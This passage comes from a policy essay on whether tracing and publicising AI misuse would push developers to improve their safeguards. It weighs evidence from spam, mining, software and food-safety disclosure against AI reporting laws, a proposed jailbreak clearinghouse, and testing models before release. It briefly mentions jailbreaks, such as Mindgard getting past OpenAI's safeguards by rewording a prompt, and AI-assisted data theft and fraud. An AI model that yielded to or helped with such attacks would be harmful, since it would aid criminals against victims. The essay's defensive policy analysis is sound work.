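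Over the next six months, neither kind of report had a statistically significant effect across all the organisations. Public listing did reduce spam from the quarter of organisations that had sent the most. The estimates imply that they sent about 25% less than similar organisations in the control group. In *Spam Shaming to Improve Cybersecurity*, Brooks describes the journal version of the study, *How Would Information Disclosure Influence Organizations’ Outbound Spam Volume?* (2016), and puts the fall at a third. Private reports may have cut the worst spammers' output by around 15% in the month after each email, but over six months the effect was too small to distinguish from chance.

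Few outsiders seem to have looked at the rankings. The website had 2,370 visitors, 79% of whom came through direct links, which He and colleagues take to be the links in their own emails. The worst spammers therefore seem to have reacted to the possibility that customers would look, the kind of expected penalty that premise 5 relies on.

The experiment can't show whether the total amount of spam fell. Criminals sometimes move to other addresses to avoid detection, so some of the missing spam may have come from unlisted networks instead. Attackers can switch between AI models in the same way.

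A later experiment, by He, Leung and colleagues, comes closer to an AI developer's situation. It covered 1,262 firms in six Asian countries and regions, and looked at phishing websites as well as spam. Firms that learned of their poor record reduced their spam, but the effect on phishing was weaker at best. Most of the firms with phishing sites were hosting companies, and according to UBC Sauder, a Canadian business school, they had less incentive to act because paying customers ran the sites. An AI developer that bans a scammer may likewise lose a paying customer.

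### Mines and software flaws

In April 2010, an explosion at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Congress responded by requiring mine owners registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to include their safety records in their financial filings. The SEC's *Mine Safety Disclosure* (2011) lists what they must report, including violations, legal actions and deaths. The government had been publishing the same information on a little-visited website since 2000.

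*The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2016) compared the mines these companies owned with mines whose owners didn't have to file. After the change, citations for safety violations fell by 11% and injuries by 13% at the companies' mines, relative to the others. The extra safety lowered labour productivity by about 0.9%. Public anger over the disaster might explain some of the improvement, but the two groups had followed similar trends for the previous decade and had responded similarly to an earlier safety law that covered both.

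Investors seem to have noticed the filings. When an inspector finds an imminent danger, the company must file a public notice within four business days. Share prices fell by an average of 0.41% after these notices, and mutual funds reduced their holdings. Both reactions were stronger than when the citation appeared only on the government's website. Funds that advertised themselves as socially responsible sold the most, so some investors apparently cared about the miners as well as the cost to the company.

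Mining accidents don't need to be traced, because anyone can find out who owns the mine. The study is therefore evidence about what happens when known facts reach people who can act on them, not about tracing itself. Developers' threat reports are much like the old mine records, because anyone can read them but most shareholders probably don't. Allmendinger and colleagues note that the SEC has declined to adopt disclosure rules specific to AI. Other researchers have proposed that companies report AI incidents on the same form that mine owners use to report imminent dangers.

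Publicity also seems to speed up repairs to software. Using records of security flaws, Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010) found in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* that once a flaw became public, the company was nearly two and a half times as likely to release a fix at any given moment. Publishing a flaw also tells attackers about it, so even a company that cared only about protecting its customers would hurry, and fear for its reputation may not be the main reason. Publishing a jailbreak likewise threatens the developer's reputation and tells attackers about the weakness.

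### Food poisoning and bacterial DNA

PulseNet, a network of American public laboratories, comes closest to closing an attribution gap. The laboratories compare the DNA of bacteria from different patients, so they can recognise when scattered cases of food poisoning share a source. Before PulseNet, many of those cases would have looked unrelated, and nobody would have searched for a contaminated product.

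States joined PulseNet at different times and to different degrees. *An Economic Evaluation of PulseNet* (Scharff, Besser and colleagues, 2016) used this variation to estimate the network's effect from data for 1994 to 2009. According to an Ohio State University article on the research, the network prevented an estimated 276,000 or so illnesses a year by preventing contamination, and about 20,000 a year by leading companies to recall contaminated food sooner. The recall estimate is imprecise. Healio (2016) gives a range of 3,750 to 33,021 for salmonella, which accounts for most of it.

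If both estimates are roughly right, preventing contamination mattered about 14 times as much as reacting to it faster. Scharff and colleagues, quoted in Krisberg (2016), think the threat of lawsuits and lost reputation led producers to change how they worked. Supporters of better AI tracing hope it would affect developers in the same way. But the comparison between states shows only that illness fell, not why. States that contributed more DNA data may also have had better health departments, for instance, which would make the network look more effective than it was.

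Since 2013, the laboratories have been moving to whole-genome sequencing, which can match bacteria more precisely. Brown, Allard and colleagues (2021), in *An economic evaluation of the Whole Genome Sequencing source tracking program*, studied outbreaks investigated by the US Food and Drug Administration. For each of three kinds of bacteria, every additional 1,000 genomes in the public database was associated with about six fewer illnesses a year. They also point out that better tracing prevents some illnesses and links others that nobody would have connected, so the recorded number can rise while the true number falls. For the same reason, better tracing of AI misuse would probably make developers' records look worse at first.

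When contaminated food makes someone sick, a laboratory can get the bacteria's DNA from the patient without the farm's help. Spam also carries the address of the network that sent it. When a model helps with a break-in, the only comparable trace may be in the developer's logs. The closest equivalent to PulseNet, which matches bacterial DNA across food poisoning cases, would be for every large developer to routinely check its logs against evidence from investigated break-ins.

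In all of these industries, outsiders gathered the evidence. Volunteers and security groups ran the traps that caught the spam, government inspectors went into the mines, and public laboratories tested the bacteria. A company couldn't improve its record by looking less hard, as an AI developer often could. Outsiders do sometimes learn of AI misuse in other ways. AI Frontiers cites a report that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members to jailbreak models for help with weapons, but doesn't name any model. The research on other industries is therefore fairly good evidence that publicity changes what companies do, but poor evidence that an AI law could produce the facts to publicise.

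### Who would see reports about AI

Several laws and voluntary schemes aim to get companies to share information about AI failures. They differ most in who receives it.

| Instrument | What it reveals | Who receives it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | "Critical safety incidents", within 15 days of discovery | A state emergency office; the public gets an anonymised yearly summary | In force since January 2026; summaries begin in 2027 |
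| New York's RAISE Act | Similar incidents, within 72 hours | A new office in the state's financial regulator | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| EU AI Act | Serious incidents involving the most capable general-purpose models | The European Commission's AI Office and national authorities | A duty since August 2025; the Commission can enforce it since August 2026 |
| Frontier Model Forum agreement | Jailbreaks, misuse data and fixes | Member developers | In place; no public figures on its use |
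| Jailbreak clearinghouse | Jailbreaks, their severity and the time each developer takes to fix them | Affected developers and governments first, then the public | A proposal |

SB 53 would not cover most of the misuse the argument is about. Apart from some failures to control a model, it mainly covers harm from catastrophic risks, which it defines as risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage in a single incident. For a cyberattack to count, the model must also have acted without meaningful human oversight. The hacker who stole Mexican government data was instructing Claude, so that theft presumably wouldn't count. The dating-app fraud wouldn't either, unless its victims lost far more than has been reported.

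The EU's definition of a serious incident is broader. It includes serious harm to a person's health, property or the environment, and serious disruption of critical infrastructure, even when the AI system led to the harm only indirectly. A break-in that closed a hospital might well qualify. But a developer can report such a case only if it connects the activity in its logs with the hospital, and the hospital may not know that AI was involved. A separate reporting duty covers AI systems classed as high-risk under the Act, such as those used in hiring. Allmendinger and colleagues point out that those reports also go to authorities, not the public.

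Customers and investors will therefore learn very little from any of the three laws. California exempts the individual reports from its public-records law, and its yearly summary won't identify the companies. The reports may still lead to public feedback, because officials who read them can ask questions, open investigations or propose stricter rules. SB 53 also allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, such as failing to report, but a developer that promptly reports a disaster doesn't owe a fine for the disaster itself.

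Customers also don't see what developers share with each other. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has arranged for members including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind to exchange information. This can stop attackers directly, as when OpenAI's tip led Anthropic to the Kenyan propaganda account, and companies may share more freely when they know their rivals' customers won't hear about it. But it doesn't penalize careless developers. Outsiders can't tell how much the members share, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the forum to publish this.

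### A clearinghouse for jailbreaks

In AI Frontiers, Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent body that would accept jailbreak reports all year round and grade their severity by a common standard. It would tell every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time, and give the developers a limited period to fix the problem before the researcher could publish. Developers would pay for the researchers' rewards. Most importantly for market feedback, the body would give customers information they could use by publishing how many jailbreaks it had received for each model, how severe they were and how long the fixes took.

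The model for this is CERT/CC, a centre at an American software institute that has coordinated reports of software flaws since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems into CERT/CC's existing process. The tool is at an early stage and depends on developers choosing to take part.

Many developers may not want to change what they do, even with better tracing. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, only OpenAI and Anthropic offer a concrete way to report jailbreaks, while Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI's successor, SpaceXAI, exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting flaws. Google says that fixing such problems "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", so it relies on feedback buttons in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some defences need only a few examples to block a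 whole class of jailbreaks. They also found that Google's buttons let users complain only about a particular response, with no way to describe a technique.

Software companies can usually repair the faulty line of code, but Mindgard got past OpenAI's new safeguards by slightly changing its prompt. A developer could therefore report fast repairs by blocking only the exact words in each report. The clearinghouse would have to try variations on a technique before recording it as fixed, which would take more staff and expertise.

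The published figures would also depend on which models researchers chose to attack. They might file 50 reports on a popular model with generous rewards and only five on a weaker one. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose that all the developers fund the rewards, which should reduce this problem. Customers would still do better to compare severity and repair times than the number of reports.

A clearinghouse can't learn of a technique that an attacker keeps secret, but it might reduce the supply of such techniques. Anthropic has warned that someone who finds a jailbreak and has no legitimate, well-paid way to report it may sell it on a black market instead. People can report a jailbreak even if nobody has used it to commit a crime, so customers could see which developers were slow to respond without anyone having to trace harm.

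### What more tracing would cost

To trace more misuse, developers would need to keep more conversations for longer, and nearly all of them belong to people who have done nothing wrong. Anthropic's customers objected even to 30 days of retention. Stored conversations can leak, and governments may demand them for reasons that have little to do with serious crime.

Investigators could reduce the intrusion by sending a developer an attacker's internet address or email account and asking only whether it matched anything in its records. If they needed to read the conversations, they could then get a court order. The developer would still be storing what innocent users wrote.

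Some attackers would respond to better tracing by moving to open-weight models. Suppose better tracing leads a developer to drive 100 attackers off its service, and 80 of them carry on with a free model that works just as well for them. The developer has removed 100 attackers, but only 20 have stopped. The gain is larger if the free model is less capable, because the other 80 then do less damage. How much tracing achieves therefore depends on how far open-weight models lag behind hosted ones, and that gap may differ between writing scams and finding new software flaws. The same limit applies to any safeguard on a hosted model, including bans on criminals, which few people would want developers to abandon for this reason.

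Reporting laws can also discourage developers, who already have reasons to stay silent about misuse, from looking for it. SB 53's 15-day reporting period begins only when the developer discovers the incident, so a developer doesn't have to report incidents it never discovers. Concern about liability led OpenAI to testify in April 2026 for a bill to limit developers' liability for mass harm, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, though it later backed away from that position.

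Mining law deals with this by sending inspectors, who must visit each surface mine at least twice a year and each underground mine at least four times. An AI regulator could hire auditors to open ordinary accounts, act like patient attackers against harmless stand-ins for real targets, and record how many accounts the developer caught. A developer could then no longer protect itself by not looking for misuse, because the auditors' results would show that it wasn't looking.

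Those results would also reduce unfair blame of the most candid company. One developer might have 1,000 serious abusers and catch 600, while another has 2,000 and catches 200. If both publish only the number they catch, the first looks three times as bad. If auditors also publish that the first catches 60% and the second 10%, customers can work out that the first has half as many abusers and catches a far larger share of them.

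California avoids the unfairness in another way, by leaving companies' names out of its summary. That should make developers less afraid to report, but it also prevents customers from rewarding careful companies. A regulator could combine the two approaches by keeping reports of individual incidents confidential and publishing each company's detection rate under its name.

### Tests that need no tracing

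A government can avoid the problem of tracing by requiring tests of a model's safeguards before release. These tests would give a developer the same reason to improve its safeguards however much misuse investigators traced.

A 2018 audit shows that published tests can change what AI companies do. Researchers found that three companies' systems misjudged the gender of people in photographs, most often for darker-skinned women. Within seven months, all three companies had released new versions. In *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Raji and Buolamwini retested them and found that the error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. They also tested two companies that the first audit hadn't named, Amazon and Kairos, whose error rates for the same group were 31.4% and 22.5%.

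The two unnamed companies are an imperfect comparison, because the auditors did not test them in the first round and they may have been improving too. The auditors also used the same photographs in both rounds, so the named companies could have tuned their systems to them. Even so, the named companies acted without a lawsuit or anyone tracing a particular injury to their products.

Existing laws require some testing of language models but don't set a pass mark. The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them against deliberate attacks. SB 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and say how much outsiders were involved. A stricter law could forbid developers to release a model if a professional team with a fixed budget found a universal jailbreak that made it help with weapons.

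Setting the budget would be difficult. A rule that allowed no successful attack would have blocked every system that AISI had tested by the end of 2025, while a low budget would let through models that a state's hackers could break. The regulator would also have to raise the standard as attackers improved, and retest hosted models after release because developers change their safeguards. For open-weight models, the test before release matters more because the developer can't recall the copies. But a user can later retrain the model to remove the refusals it had when it passed.

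Tests would also shift developers' spending toward whatever the tests measured. A regulator can easily check whether a model gives instructions for making a nerve agent, but a test for fraud is much harder to write because a scammer's messages can look innocent.
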